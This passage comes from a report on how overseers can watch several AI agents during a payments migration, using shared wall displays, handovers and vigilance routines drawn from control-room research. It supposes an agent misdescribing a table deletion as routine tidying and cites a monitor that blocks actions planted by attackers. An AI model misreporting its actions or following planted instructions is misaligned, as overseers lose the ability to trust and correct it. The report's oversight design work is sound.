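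Physical laws are only one of the three kinds of limit they recommend displaying. The others are the system's purposes and the way its designers built and connected its parts, and software has both. Some software rules are also nearly as firm as physical laws. For example, a job that reads a table will fail if the table no longer exists, and nobody can restore deleted data without a copy.

Other supporters of the method define it more broadly. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), by one of the method's developers, describes it as a process for exploring work that doesn't lead to any particular form of display. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014), in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrate on helping people think productively. A broad definition makes the method easier to apply to software, but it also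 makes the method's success in power plants weaker evidence that a payments display will work.

Better evidence comes from fields where human decisions matter more. *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* (2012) found that the ecological interface had significant advantages over the existing one on six of seven measures. This only partly answers the objection, because military units still move through physical space.

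The method is worth trying for known dependencies between agents, where the rules are clear. It helped nuclear crews in unforeseen events, but there is less reason to expect that benefit here. The payments team should label each bar with who set the rule and when it expires, so that overseers can question a rule that may be out of date.

### Limits that nobody drew

The designer may also leave out a limit that turns out to matter. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that users of such a display have to trust its designer. In their shoe example, lace tension would help someone diagnose a broken lace, but none of the 15 dials shows it.

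One argument for drawing limits on a display is that a plant's original design and the laws of physics restrict what operators can do about any fault, including one nobody expected. A display that shows both should therefore still be useful when such a fault occurs. The argument is less convincing for AI agents, which can write new scripts as they work and so change what is possible.

A missing limit may be more dangerous on a good display than on a poor one, because people who have a good display check other sources less. In the anaesthesia experiment, eight participants never used the ordinary monitor when they had the ecological display. A payments overseer could likewise take an empty stretch of a row to mean that deletion is safe, when nobody has checked which plans need those tables.

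The screen should therefore distinguish "checked, no known need" from "not checked", for example by leaving the first white and hatching the second in grey. Overseers should also be able to add bars during the move. If an engineer remembers that the monthly accounts use one of the old tables, she can draw a bar there without waiting for a designer to revise the screen.

### Records that the agents do not write

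A clear picture based on false data could be worse than a confusing one, because people may believe it more readily. If the screen relied on agent 7's own progress reports to show its actions, and the agent described the deletion as routine tidying, the diamond might never appear. The team should get data on planned actions from the scheduler, on table use from the database's access log, and on backups from the backup system.

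The consequence view in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* depends on this kind of evidence. Its monitor records the tool calls an agent makes and their effects, tracks which files came from which, and never reads the agent's own account. In a separate test without the 80 volunteers, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alerts on 120 harmless cases.

The monitor could also block actions in runs where an attacker had planted instructions. Runs with a harmful result fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one AI agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. These were prepared scenarios with complete records, so the monitor would probably do worse in a company whose tools record only some of what agents do.

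In a test with incomplete records, the monitor caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. When it lacks evidence, it returns "unknown" instead of "safe". Blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. The payments screen could instead mark the gap and prompt an overseer to check it, if this doesn't happen too often.

Research on process plants supports this. When Reising and Sanderson compared an ecological display with a conventional diagram, people diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and a full set of sensors. A team with patchy records may gain more from fixing them than from improving its graphics.

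Even complete system records don't show what a plan will need later, such as the old tables that agent 3 will need. An engineer should therefore confirm the bar for the undo plan before the move begins, and the screen should draw a dashed outline around any bar based only on what an agent has reported.

If an agent claims a table that it doesn't need, an overseer wastes a few minutes checking, but if it drops a claim that it does need, the team could be unable to roll back. Agents can therefore add bars to the screen without approval, but a person should have to approve shortening or removing one.

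## Sharing one display across a team and between shifts

The payments screen would work for one overseer at her own desk. If it hangs where all three overseers can see it, each can also see what the others are looking at.

### Following colleagues as well as the work

In *Collaboration and control*, Heath and Luff (1992) studied London Underground line control rooms. On the Bakerloo line, a controller managed the gaps between trains while an information assistant made announcements to passengers. They sat side by side, facing a large diagram whose lights showed where the trains were.

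When someone finds a suspect package, staff may have to evacuate a station, close part of the line and reschedule trains and crews, without time to brief each other. *Technology and social interaction* (Heath, Knoblauch and Luff, 2000) explains how they stay coordinated. A controller who is rescheduling trains talks through the changes aloud so that colleagues can follow. In radio calls to drivers, staff pronounce certain words so that others in the room can pick them up. An assistant can then announce a delay before anyone tells them about it.

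Colleagues can also correct each other without speaking. AcaWiki's summary of *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, Heath and Luff's 1991 paper on the Bakerloo line, describes a controller who was on the telephone and ignoring a crisis on the railway. The assistant got the controller's attention by glancing quickly back and forth between the diagram and a monitor. Such a signal works only if each person can tell what the other is looking at, and Heath and Luff warned that separate displays would undermine that awareness.

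Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* describes a more gradual way to get a colleague's attention. Mackay followed one team of air traffic controllers near Paris for four months, took notes on more than 100 hours of their work, and visited seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. At each position, a radar controller usually talks to the pilots while a planning controller prepares the incoming traffic. The planning controller keeps a new flight strip out of her colleague's sight until it matters. She moves it to the edge of his view when he should deal with it soon, and puts it on top of his strips if it is urgent. He can still leave it until he reaches a good stopping point. An alert queue usually can't do this, because the software has no information about what the overseer is doing.

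Space shuttle flight controllers kept a shared view of the mission by listening over headsets, typically to at least four open voice channels at once. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, 1999) draws on over 130 hours of observation during four missions and 27 simulations. On one mission, the controller for mechanical systems announced a hydraulic leak, and many colleagues immediately began listening to that controller's channel with support staff. The controller initially recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three. Soon afterwards, every controller had to estimate how a shorter mission would affect their own system, and those who had been listening had a head start.

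Listening in also reduced interruptions. Before calling a colleague, controllers would listen to that person's channel to judge how busy they were.

People who aren't on duty can learn and help in the same way. Mission controllers who had no role in a launch preferred following it over the voice channels in an empty room to watching from the observation deck. They said they learned more that way. In Paris, team members without a position stood chatting near their working colleagues, then broke off mid-sentence to answer a telephone. A senior controller told Mackay that they did this deliberately, as training. A new overseer on the payments team could also learn which deletions are suspicious by watching an experienced colleague select and question them on the wall.

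### What the field studies leave open

None of these researchers compared a team that shared a view with a similar team that did not. Their observations establish that skilled teams regularly use what they see and hear of each other, and describe in detail how they do it. They can't show how many errors this prevents, or whether teams without a shared view would find another way to coordinate. Patterson and colleagues set out to explain why the voice channels succeed, and their main evidence of success is that controllers widely accept them. Mackay saw two aircraft come too close several times, but she does not estimate how much more often this would have happened without shared strips.

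The experiments that removed flight strips found little harm, but they mostly measured controllers individually, so they could easily have missed the loss of a shared view.

The people in these studies also knew each other's jobs well. Student controllers in Paris, for example, usually take three years to qualify. Three overseers who met last month may see a colleague staring at the backups row and not know why.

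### Experiments with shared screens

Nuclear control rooms should be a good place to test large shared screens. In older control rooms, wall panels showed the whole plant to everyone. When plants moved to computers, operators spent more time at their own workstations, and designers worried that crews could no longer see each other's work. Large overview displays were partly a response to this concern.

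There is little evidence that large shared displays help. Fernandes, Bloch and colleagues note in *Perceived Usefulness and Usability of Overview Displays in Nuclear Control Rooms* that these displays have existed for years, but data on how they affect crews' performance are still lacking. User feedback suggests that the displays give a crew common ground, though it also includes complaints about readability and consistency. This feedback doesn't establish that crews with a large screen notice more faults.

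Experiments outside real control rooms offer some support for shared displays. Banks and McKeran had pairs of people run a simulated process plant with either shared or separate displays. Pairs with shared displays did better if they could stay aware of the situation without repeatedly questioning each other. They benefited when faults arose, because they had less to explain and negotiate.

In a 1999 US Air Force simulation of aircraft defence, shared displays also improved team performance, but only in later trials. Teams were slower when they first received one. Another experiment, with three-person teams, found no significant effect of a shared screen on individual tasks. Sharing will therefore probably help the payments team mainly when something goes wrong, and the team should practise with the wall screen for several sessions before judging it.

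More sharing is not always better. Marusich (2016) cites earlier research in which well-connected military teams sometimes had a poorer shared understanding of the situation, and more information did not necessarily lead to better decisions.

### One common view, with private detail

The three overseers don't all need the same information. Heath and colleagues cite research by Charles and Marjorie Harness Goodwin at an airport, where staff worked from many local views and had no master overview. People with different jobs drew different but compatible conclusions from the same camera image.

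A team can have both a shared display and individual screens. The control room at Finland's Olkiluoto 3 nuclear plant is designed for a normal shift of three operators, with eight screens each and three large overview walls in the middle of the room. The payments team could do this on a smaller scale, with the rows on the wall and the traces and commands on each overseer's own monitor. The wall and monitors should use the same data, or the overseers may argue about a difference that exists only between their screens.

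The wall should show conclusions that colleagues can use, such as "needed until the end of the eighth hour", rather than everything each person can see. Patterson and colleagues argue that letting every controller open every other controller's data screens would be less useful than the voice channels, because each controller would have to interpret raw readings that a specialist had already interpreted. Giving three overseers access to all twelve traces has the same weakness.

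The rows should also stay where they are. At the Maastricht centre, controllers had electronic flight strips that rearranged themselves, and over two days of observation Mackay saw only one person use them, a student taking a qualification test. The others told her the automatic sorting made the strips useless. If the payments rows moved whenever something became urgent, an overseer who heard a colleague say "third row" might look up at the wrong tables.

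### Notes and marks of attention

People will write notes whether or not the designer gives them a place for it. At Amsterdam's approach centre, Mackay's host told her that controllers never wrote on strips any more, then gave her about 50 used ones. She found writing on 80% of them. Where the centre had introduced new technology to reduce strip use, she found handwritten notes on desks and sticky notes on the radar.

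For *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2001) collected about 220 hours of observations at five American centres and interviewed controllers about particular marks. Controllers said the most frequent and important marks mainly helped with memory and communication, including messages to whoever took over the position. These are controllers' own judgments rather than measured effects, but the researchers conclude from them that an electronic replacement for the strips loses the communication benefit unless both controllers can see it.

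On the payments screen, an overseer should be able to attach a note to a row in a few seconds. Speed matters because controllers in Mackay's study wrote as little as possible when traffic became complex, which is also when a colleague is most likely to need the note. Each note should show its writer's name, the time and an expiry date, so that readers know whom to ask and when to doubt it.

The screen can also show who is looking at what. When an overseer selects a row, her initials could appear beside it with the time of her last check. This would replace some of what the Bakerloo staff learned from each other's glances. However, the initials show only that she selected the row, and colleagues may assume she found nothing wrong. They should therefore fade after five minutes, when the next scan is due.

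### When the overseers are in different places

If the three overseers work from three cities, they can share the rows, notes and initials, but they can't see each other lean forward or hear each other mutter. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that remote teams find it harder to anticipate what colleagues need because they communicate only through tools. They suggest a shared record that people and AI systems build together, in which people can annotate and revise past events. They also suggest a log that operators can use to catch up after losing their connection. Their paper proposes directions for research, using automated ports as an example, and does not test these ideas.

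Mission control offers a more proven model, since its front-room controllers and support staff sat in different rooms. Anyone could listen to any channel, but each person could speak on only a few. Managers set up conference channels in advance for groups that would need to talk during predictable failures, because creating a channel during a failure would take too long. Three remote overseers could keep one voice channel open throughout the move and reserve a second for long discussions. An open channel also produces steady noise, so they would need to agree on what is worth saying.

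### Three watchers can be worse than one

The main danger of a shared screen is that everyone assumes someone else is watching it. By the earlier estimate, one overseer who scans the screen every five minutes has an 84% chance of noticing agent 7's deletion within the 10 minutes available. If three overseers each did this independently, the chance that all of them missed it would be about 0.4% (0.16³).

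But suppose each of them looks only every 20 minutes because two others are also watching. Each person then has a 50% chance of looking during the 10 minutes, and a 60% chance of noticing the problem if they do, which gives a 30% chance overall. The chance that at least one of the three notices is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which is lower than the chance for one person who knows that the job is hers. Three people do better than that one person only if each of them looks at least every 13 minutes or so.

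The remedy is to put one person's name on each row. In mission control, one controller answered for the electrical systems and another for the payloads, although everyone could listen in. When air traffic controllers in Paris split a busy position in two, whoever picks up a strip becomes responsible for that aircraft, and everyone can see it happen. Colleagues still check each other's work, but they know who is responsible for each aircraft.

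The payments team should assign people to rows rather than to agents. If one overseer were responsible for agent 3 and another for agent 7, each would be responsible for only half of the conflict between the agents. The overseer who owns the row for the old tables is responsible for anything that happens to those tables, whichever agent does it. She scans her row every five minutes and arranges cover before she leaves the room. One overseer should also own the entries that span the rows, such as total spending.

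Sharing can also spread a mistake. If the first person to see the diamond calls it routine tidying, the other two may accept this without looking properly. Mission controllers guarded against this after the hydraulic leak. The mechanical systems controller and a support specialist each estimated the leak rate before comparing figures. They settled on 0.3% to 0.6% a minute, safely below the 1% at which the crew would have abandoned the ascent.

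On another flight, controllers and engineers considered 19 explanations for odd pressure readings in a fuel pump. After several days they settled on water that had frozen and thawed in the fuel line, but a rival explanation was a leak that would have started a fire on re-entry. The payments team won't have that long, but it can still pause a doubtful job and have two overseers each write down what they expect it to do before either speaks.

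### A handover in the fourth hour

In Paris, a radar controller who takes over a position rarely needs more than a minute before directing traffic. The incoming controller looks over the flight strips and the radar, and sometimes asks a question or two about an annotation. The outgoing controller stays nearby for about five minutes in case of trouble. Some senior controllers who seldom write on their strips quickly annotate them just before the next team arrives.

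A payments handover should take longer than one between air traffic controllers. Aircraft stay in the Paris sectors for about 25 minutes on average, so much of what a controller needs to know is recent. In the payments move, a decision from the first hour can still matter in the fifth. Similarly, according to AcaWiki's summary, Bakerloo line staff needed both the displays and knowledge of what had gone wrong earlier that day to make sense of a colleague's cues.

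Suppose the owner of the old tables and backups rows goes off shift 3 hours and 45 minutes into the move. The incoming overseer first reads the screen alone for a few minutes to form her own view and questions. Then she and the outgoing owner go through it together.

| Subject | What the incoming overseer can read | What her colleague must tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Old tables | Agent 3's bar runs to the end of the eighth hour | The company will not give up its way back early, even if the copying finishes ahead of time |
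| Backups | A note: the backup of the old tables failed its restore test, and a new one will not be ready until the sixth hour | Which engineer is making the new backup, and that he sounded unsure about the time |
| Agent 7 | No scheduled deletions | Its morning plan mentions a clean-up without naming any tables, and nobody has asked it which ones |
| Computing budget | Spending is slightly ahead of copying | She has just paused some optional tests, so the gap should close |

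The spoken column holds doubts, unfinished questions and the reasons for recent decisions, which people seldom write down. Agent 7's vague plan is the most important item in the table, even though the screen shows nothing unusual about it. Patterson (2004) examined how people used 21 handover strategies in mission control, nuclear power, and railway and ambulance dispatching, so a good screen is unlikely to be enough on its own.

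The incoming overseer should then say what she expects on each row during the next hour. Astronauts similarly read commands back to mission control, which let controllers check that the astronauts had heard correctly. If she says that nobody should delete anything from the old tables before the eighth hour ends, her colleague can correct her if she is wrong, and she can recognize a diamond on that row as contrary to what she expected. Finally, she puts her own name on both rows. If a rota changed the names automatically, the screen could show an owner who had not yet arrived.

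Twenty-five minutes later, agent 7 schedules its deletion of the old tables. Without the note about the backups, the new overseer might assume that the company could restore the tables from a backup, and either let the job run or spend time checking. The writer also attached the note to the old tables' row, so it appears beside the diamond.

The note also gives her more time to notice the deletion. A newcomer could easily be one of the slow overseers who need 12 minutes to understand the conflict. She needs another 4 minutes to decide and act, which leaves 4 of the 20 minutes to notice it. If she scans every 5 minutes, there is an 80% chance that a scan falls within those 4 minutes. If each scan has a 60% chance of spotting the problem, her chance of noticing in time is 48%. If the note and the conversation cut her time to understand to 5 minutes, she has 11 minutes to notice, enough for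 two scans and sometimes a third, and her chance rises to about 86%. These times are invented, so the team's rehearsals should include overseers who have just taken over, to measure how long they really need.

The other two overseers should change shifts at different times, so that someone in the room always remembers the morning. The team also needs a way to brief people who arrive during a problem, such as the backup engineer. Patterson and Woods (2001), in *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, studied this because organisations increasingly want to run quiet periods with fewer staff and call in specialists when trouble starts. Showing the engineer the old tables' row, the note and the minutes remaining would be a reasonable start.

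Someone must remove the note once the new backup passes its test. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that obsolete information can mislead both people and AI systems, and suggest that software could prompt operators to decide whether an old entry still applies. When the note on the payments screen reaches its expiry time, the software could ask the row's owner whether it still applies, and should keep the note in view until she answers.

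## Keeping overseers reasoning while the agents run well

A person can look at a screen for hours without thinking about what it shows. An overseer who scanned the payments screen every five minutes would have seen nothing wrong about 50 times before agent 7 scheduled its deletion. If those scans halved her chance of spotting the conflict on each later scan, from the 60% assumed earlier to 30%, her chance over two scans would fall from 84% to 51%. That is about the same as her chance if she opened the agents' traces in turn, so the permanent display would have lost its advantage.

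### Two hours at Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer that moved in steps like a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally moved twice the usual distance. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 review chapter from the US National Research Council, says that detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

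Often the observers could still tell signals from non-signals just as well, but they wanted stronger evidence before reporting a signal. This may be a sensible response to learning that signals are rare. In the payments move, one of the 30 deletions is dangerous. An overseer who just wanted to be right as often as possible should call a deletion dangerous only when the evidence favours danger by more than 29 to 1.

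That is the wrong goal for the payments team, because missing the dangerous deletion costs far more than pausing a harmless one. She should pause a deletion when:

strength of evidence for danger > (harmless deletions ÷ dangerous deletions) × (cost of a needless pause ÷ cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless pause, the threshold is 29 ÷ 100, or 0.29. She should then pause some deletions even when the evidence leans towards harmless. The team should tell its overseers this before the move starts, since hours of harmless deletions will make them less inclined to pause.

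Mackworth's clock is a harsher test of attention than the payments screen. People miss fewer signals when the signals last longer, and a double step is over in a moment, while the diamond for agent 7's deletion stays up for 20 minutes. The review also reports that watching is more demanding when people must compare what they see with something in memory. On the payments screen, the overseer can see both the deletion and the undo plan, so she can compare them without relying on memory. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, detection hardly declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. Her attention will therefore probably decline less than that of Mackworth's observers, but the team can't assume it will stay constant.

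### Trusting agents that usually succeed

People also check less when a system has a good record, which researchers call complacency. Some of this is reasonable, since nobody has time to check everything, but it becomes dangerous when people stop checking without noticing. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described examining a system's work at first, then deciding it was doing a good job and leaving it alone. Several did not realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

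The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

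Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in only 35 did their targeted checks produce evidence that could reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. On the payments screen, looking to see whether everything seems normal could likewise miss a problem that a more specific question might reveal, such as whether anything will happen to the old tables before agent 3's bar ends.

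Participants seemed to check more after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. The 1-in-11 figure comes from just six people and is suspiciously low. If the effect of a failure merely wore off, participants should have gone back to fixing about 39% of silent defects, as they did before a round's visible failure, rather than 9%. The payments team can't count on agent 5's failed tests to keep anyone alert to agent 7.

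### Controlling traffic and watching it

Someone who only watches may also understand less than someone who does the work. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, software that supplies specialist advice. After the system failed, slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They thought awareness was lower most likely because people were passively receiving information instead of actively working on the problem. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on their level of control over the task.

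Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested the same idea in 2001 on 14 or 18 air traffic controllers, depending on the account. Each controller handled some simulated traffic normally and monitored other traffic in which pilots kept their own aircraft apart. When monitoring, controllers only clicked a button if they saw two aircraft heading too close together. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, an online summary, reports that they gave an average of 251 seconds' warning when in control and 197 when monitoring. Monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes in heavy traffic but caused no delay in moderate traffic. Controllers missed about as many conflicts when monitoring as when in control.

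Willems and Truitt made a similar comparison in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (1999), with 16 controllers from 12 American centres. During each 30-minute session they telephoned the controller with six questions. Half were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was higher, and half about the future, such as which would reach a certain point first. Controllers monitoring busy traffic took about twice as long to answer questions about the present as they did in the other conditions. They also remembered fewer aircraft positions afterwards, but believed their awareness was as good as when they were in control.

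Monitoring did not slow controllers' answers to questions about the future. This counts against the claim that passive monitoring damages foresight, though Metzger and Parasuraman's monitors did detect conflicts later. Perhaps controllers could work out the answers from the radar once they had heard the question. With only three such questions per session, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

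The monitors in both air traffic experiments could see the radar the whole time but were still less well informed than active controllers, so a permanent view was not enough by itself. Controllers whose strips the researchers had glued together did no worse than others, but they were still deciding where aircraft should go. For overseers, making decisions probably matters more than working with their hands.

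### Five ways to keep people thinking

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible countermeasures in a position paper but test none of them. They mark two as new proposals, both untested. One tracks whether an overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. Most of the rest draw on research in other settings, and no known study has tested any of the five measures below on a team watching AI agents on a shared display.

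Predicting an agent's next step may help overseers keep reasoning, but the evidence is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers record their own view before they see the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't anchor theirs. Earlier experiments with AI advice found that making people think first can reduce their reliance on wrong answers, though people may like such systems less. Willems and Truitt also cite older studies in which people remembered things better when they had done them themselves.

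**Keeping part of the work.** *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes sharing a task between person and machine as a way to keep people involved. In a newer example from air traffic control, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) examines plans at the Maastricht centre to automate simple flights completely while controllers keep the complex ones. The usual alternative, automating a little more of every flight, can lead to boredom, loss of skill and poorer awareness. Controllers in De Rooij's simulations preferred to divide flights by how they interact rather than by area. The experiments mainly concerned how to divide the flights, so they don't establish that controllers who keep the complex ones notice the automation's mistakes sooner.

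The payments agents could prepare deletions of shared tables but leave the overseers to schedule them. The overseer would choose a time for each deletion and record which plans still need the table. With thirty deletions, each overseer would handle ten in eight hours, which would take half an hour at three minutes each. But if she only ever accepts the time an agent suggests, she is back to answering approval prompts.

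**Rotating roles.** Mackworth found that breaks and shorter watches improved detection. In a later experiment with simulated sentry duty, soldiers took longer to detect targets as a three-hour watch went on, and the researchers recommended watches of an hour at most. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving people breaks, moving them between tasks and having them do some work without AI.

The payments overseers don't watch the screen continuously, so they may not need a limit as strict as an hour. Swapping rows every hour would also require a full handover each time. It would be easier for each overseer to keep her rows and leave the room for ten minutes every hour while a named colleague scans those rows. The breaks would take about 70 minutes of an eight-hour shift, not counting the time she spends covering for others.

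**Planting faults.** *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who practise with frequent signals detect more later, even when signals are rare. The payments team should therefore fill its rehearsals with conflicts between agents rather than reproduce a typical quiet day. It can also plant a few conflicts during the real move, using jobs that appear on the screen but cannot run. If three planted conflicts join the 30 deletions, the odds against danger fall from 29 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so an overseer has more reason to take a suspicious mark seriously. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining after a missed fault. The planted faults must vary, or overseers will learn to recognise them instead of thinking about conflicts.

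**Giving feedback on misses.** Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants aimed their checks better and interpreted what they found better, but did not check more often. One participant, who had thought all three solutions were right, began to suspect a trap after learning that one was wrong.

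Every participant received this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The three kinds of task also came in the same order in the second round, which could have helped people guess where a defect would be. Feedback is still worth trying because it takes little effort. When an overseer misses a planted conflict, a colleague can show her that day what was on the screen and which question would have exposed it. This probably won't make her less confident, since the participants' confidence barely changed.

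### What a better interface did for eight tutors

These measures will achieve little if overseers see no point in the work. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

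Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed oversight work for much longer. For three months, eight university tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes, including new interface features and a revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments.

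The two most helpful features were a filter for choosing which conversations to review, which seven tutors valued, and a page for sharing interesting cases, which gave the tutors a sense of community. The tutors also used the filter to find the most stimulating conversations. Choosing traces that way would be risky on the payments move, because Agent 7's trace looked routine and an overseer who picked the interesting ones might never open it. Overseers could choose their extra reading, but not which rows they scan.

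The researchers used the tutors' comments to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether later comments had any effect. A "thank you for your feedback" message would not have fixed this, because the interface did not determine whether their work mattered. When a payments overseer pauses a job, someone should investigate, and the screen should then show her what they found and whether the pause prevented harm.

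The tutors also lacked a common standard for what counted as bad behaviour by the assistant. One tutor noticed having treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show where people disagree about it, but somebody with authority has to set it. Likewise, the company's managers must decide how long to keep the old tables and how much delay to accept to protect them. Otherwise, two overseers could reason carefully about the same deletion and reach opposite decisions.

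The tutors used the changed interface for only about three weeks, and the study recorded how they experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught. It gives good reasons why oversight becomes tedious, but it doesn't show that more interesting work is more accurate.

### A prediction every half hour

The payments team can combine prediction with feedback in a short routine. Every 30 minutes, each overseer turns away from the wall and writes down the next irreversible action she expects anywhere in the move. She includes the agent, the tables, the approximate time and what must be true for the action to be safe. Then she compares her note with the wall. If she has forgotten a mark that was already there, her understanding of the current state is out of date. If she finds one she would never have expected, she asks about it. She also checks her previous note against what has happened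 since.

The three overseers should do this ten minutes apart, so that two are always free to watch. Someone then compares the whole wall with a fresh expectation every ten minutes, so at least one comparison falls within the ten minutes the team has to notice agent 7's deletion. If only one overseer followed the routine, the chance of that would be one in three.

Suppose the new owner of the old tables writes her note four hours into the move. She expects agent 11 to delete its temporary copies within half an hour, which is safe because no other agent reads them. She also repeats her expectation from the handover that nobody should delete anything from the old tables before the eighth hour ends. Ten minutes later, agent 7's diamond appears on the old tables' row and contradicts her note.

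The cost for an overseer who works all eight hours is moderate:

| Part of the routine | Times per shift | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a prediction and compare it with the wall | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Follow up a surprise | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | | | 42 |

That is just under 9% of her shift, and it comes to 126 minutes for three overseers. The times are guesses, and the team should measure them in rehearsal.

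The writing routine must not replace the five-minute scans. If it raised her chance of spotting the conflict from 60% to 70% per scan, her chance over two scans would rise from 84% to 91%. But if writing made her skip one of the two scans, her chance would fall to 70%, below the 84% she would have had without the routine. Two minutes of writing fit between scans. If a surprise takes longer to write about, a colleague should scan her rows until she has finished.

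Her predictions could also repeat the agents' plans. Faas and colleagues raise a similar concern about tutors who valued learning from the assistant. They worry that overseers who form their judgments from a system become less able to judge it independently. So the most important part of the note is why the action would be safe, and she should base that on information from engineers and the database's own records rather than on the agent's explanation.

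### Signs that the routine has become a ritual

After a few weeks, overseers may fill in the notes as automatically as people click through approval prompts, which they refuse less often later in a session. The team can check for this by looking at how often the notes say "nothing expected". With 30 deletions in eight hours, an average half hour has 1.9 new ones. If they arrive at random, about 15% of half hours have none (e^−1.9), so that entry should be fairly rare.

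| What to check | Probably still thinking | Probably a ritual |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing expected" | In roughly 15% of notes | In half of them or more |
| Changes over time | Notes change when plans change | Notes repeat the last one despite new marks |
| Differences between overseers | Each adds something from her own rows | All three write the same words |
| Surprises | Some lead to a question or a pause | None leads to anything for a week |
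| A planted job that contradicts a note | She questions it | She writes the next note without mentioning it |

No single sign is conclusive. An overseer who keeps writing "nothing expected" may be thinking hard but unable to see the agents' plans, in which case the team should give her access. The planted job is the best check, because it depends on what she does rather than what she writes.

Counting keystrokes or clicks would be a poor substitute. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 62% of their time not typing in tasks where they fixed a silent defect, compared with 42.5% in tasks where they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, so rewarding activity could penalise the more careful overseer.

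Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring overseers is also a form of workplace surveillance. Employers could use the results to judge performance, and people who know this may try to score well instead of doing the job well. An overseer who expects a manager to score her predictions will make safe ones, such as predicting an action already shown on the wall display. The overseers should review the notes among themselves and keep them out of performance reviews.

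If the signs of ritual persist for two weeks, the team could ask the question less often or change it, for example to what would make agent 3's undo plan fail in the next hour. Enforcing the routine more strictly is unlikely to help. If overseers still question no more of the planted jobs than they did before the routine, the team should drop it and use the 42 minutes for breaks or for reading the agents' plans.

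## What trials of agent dashboards have found

No known trial has measured whether a dashboard helps people foresee what AI agents will do next. The few trials from 2026 measured how much work people finish with several agents, how well they track that work, or how well they judge it afterwards. The results are better for finishing and tracking work than for judging it.

### Sixteen developers with an always-open dashboard

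ParallelPilot, which Long and colleagues built, comes closest to the payments screen. Before the agents start, its planning view shows which tickets (small coding jobs) depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes an order and an agent for each. A log then records what every agent does, in full and in short summaries. The dashboard stays open beside the developer's other tools and updates about every 2.5 seconds. It shows each ticket as a card in a column for finished, running or upcoming work. A card turns yellow and blinks when its agent has stalled, hit an error or asked a question.

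Sixteen developers at Microsoft each worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one with only GitHub Copilot, an ordinary coding assistant. Each app had six tickets and a 20-minute limit, and the researchers varied which setup came first. The table shows averages, and the last five rows are participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
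| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Sense of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Tickets per minute rose by 63%, and 14 of the 16 developers finished all six tickets, compared with 8 using ordinary tools. The researchers checked that the code contained the changes each ticket asked for. But they did not require anyone to review code and did not measure how accurately people checked it, so the trial is much stronger evidence of speed than of quality.

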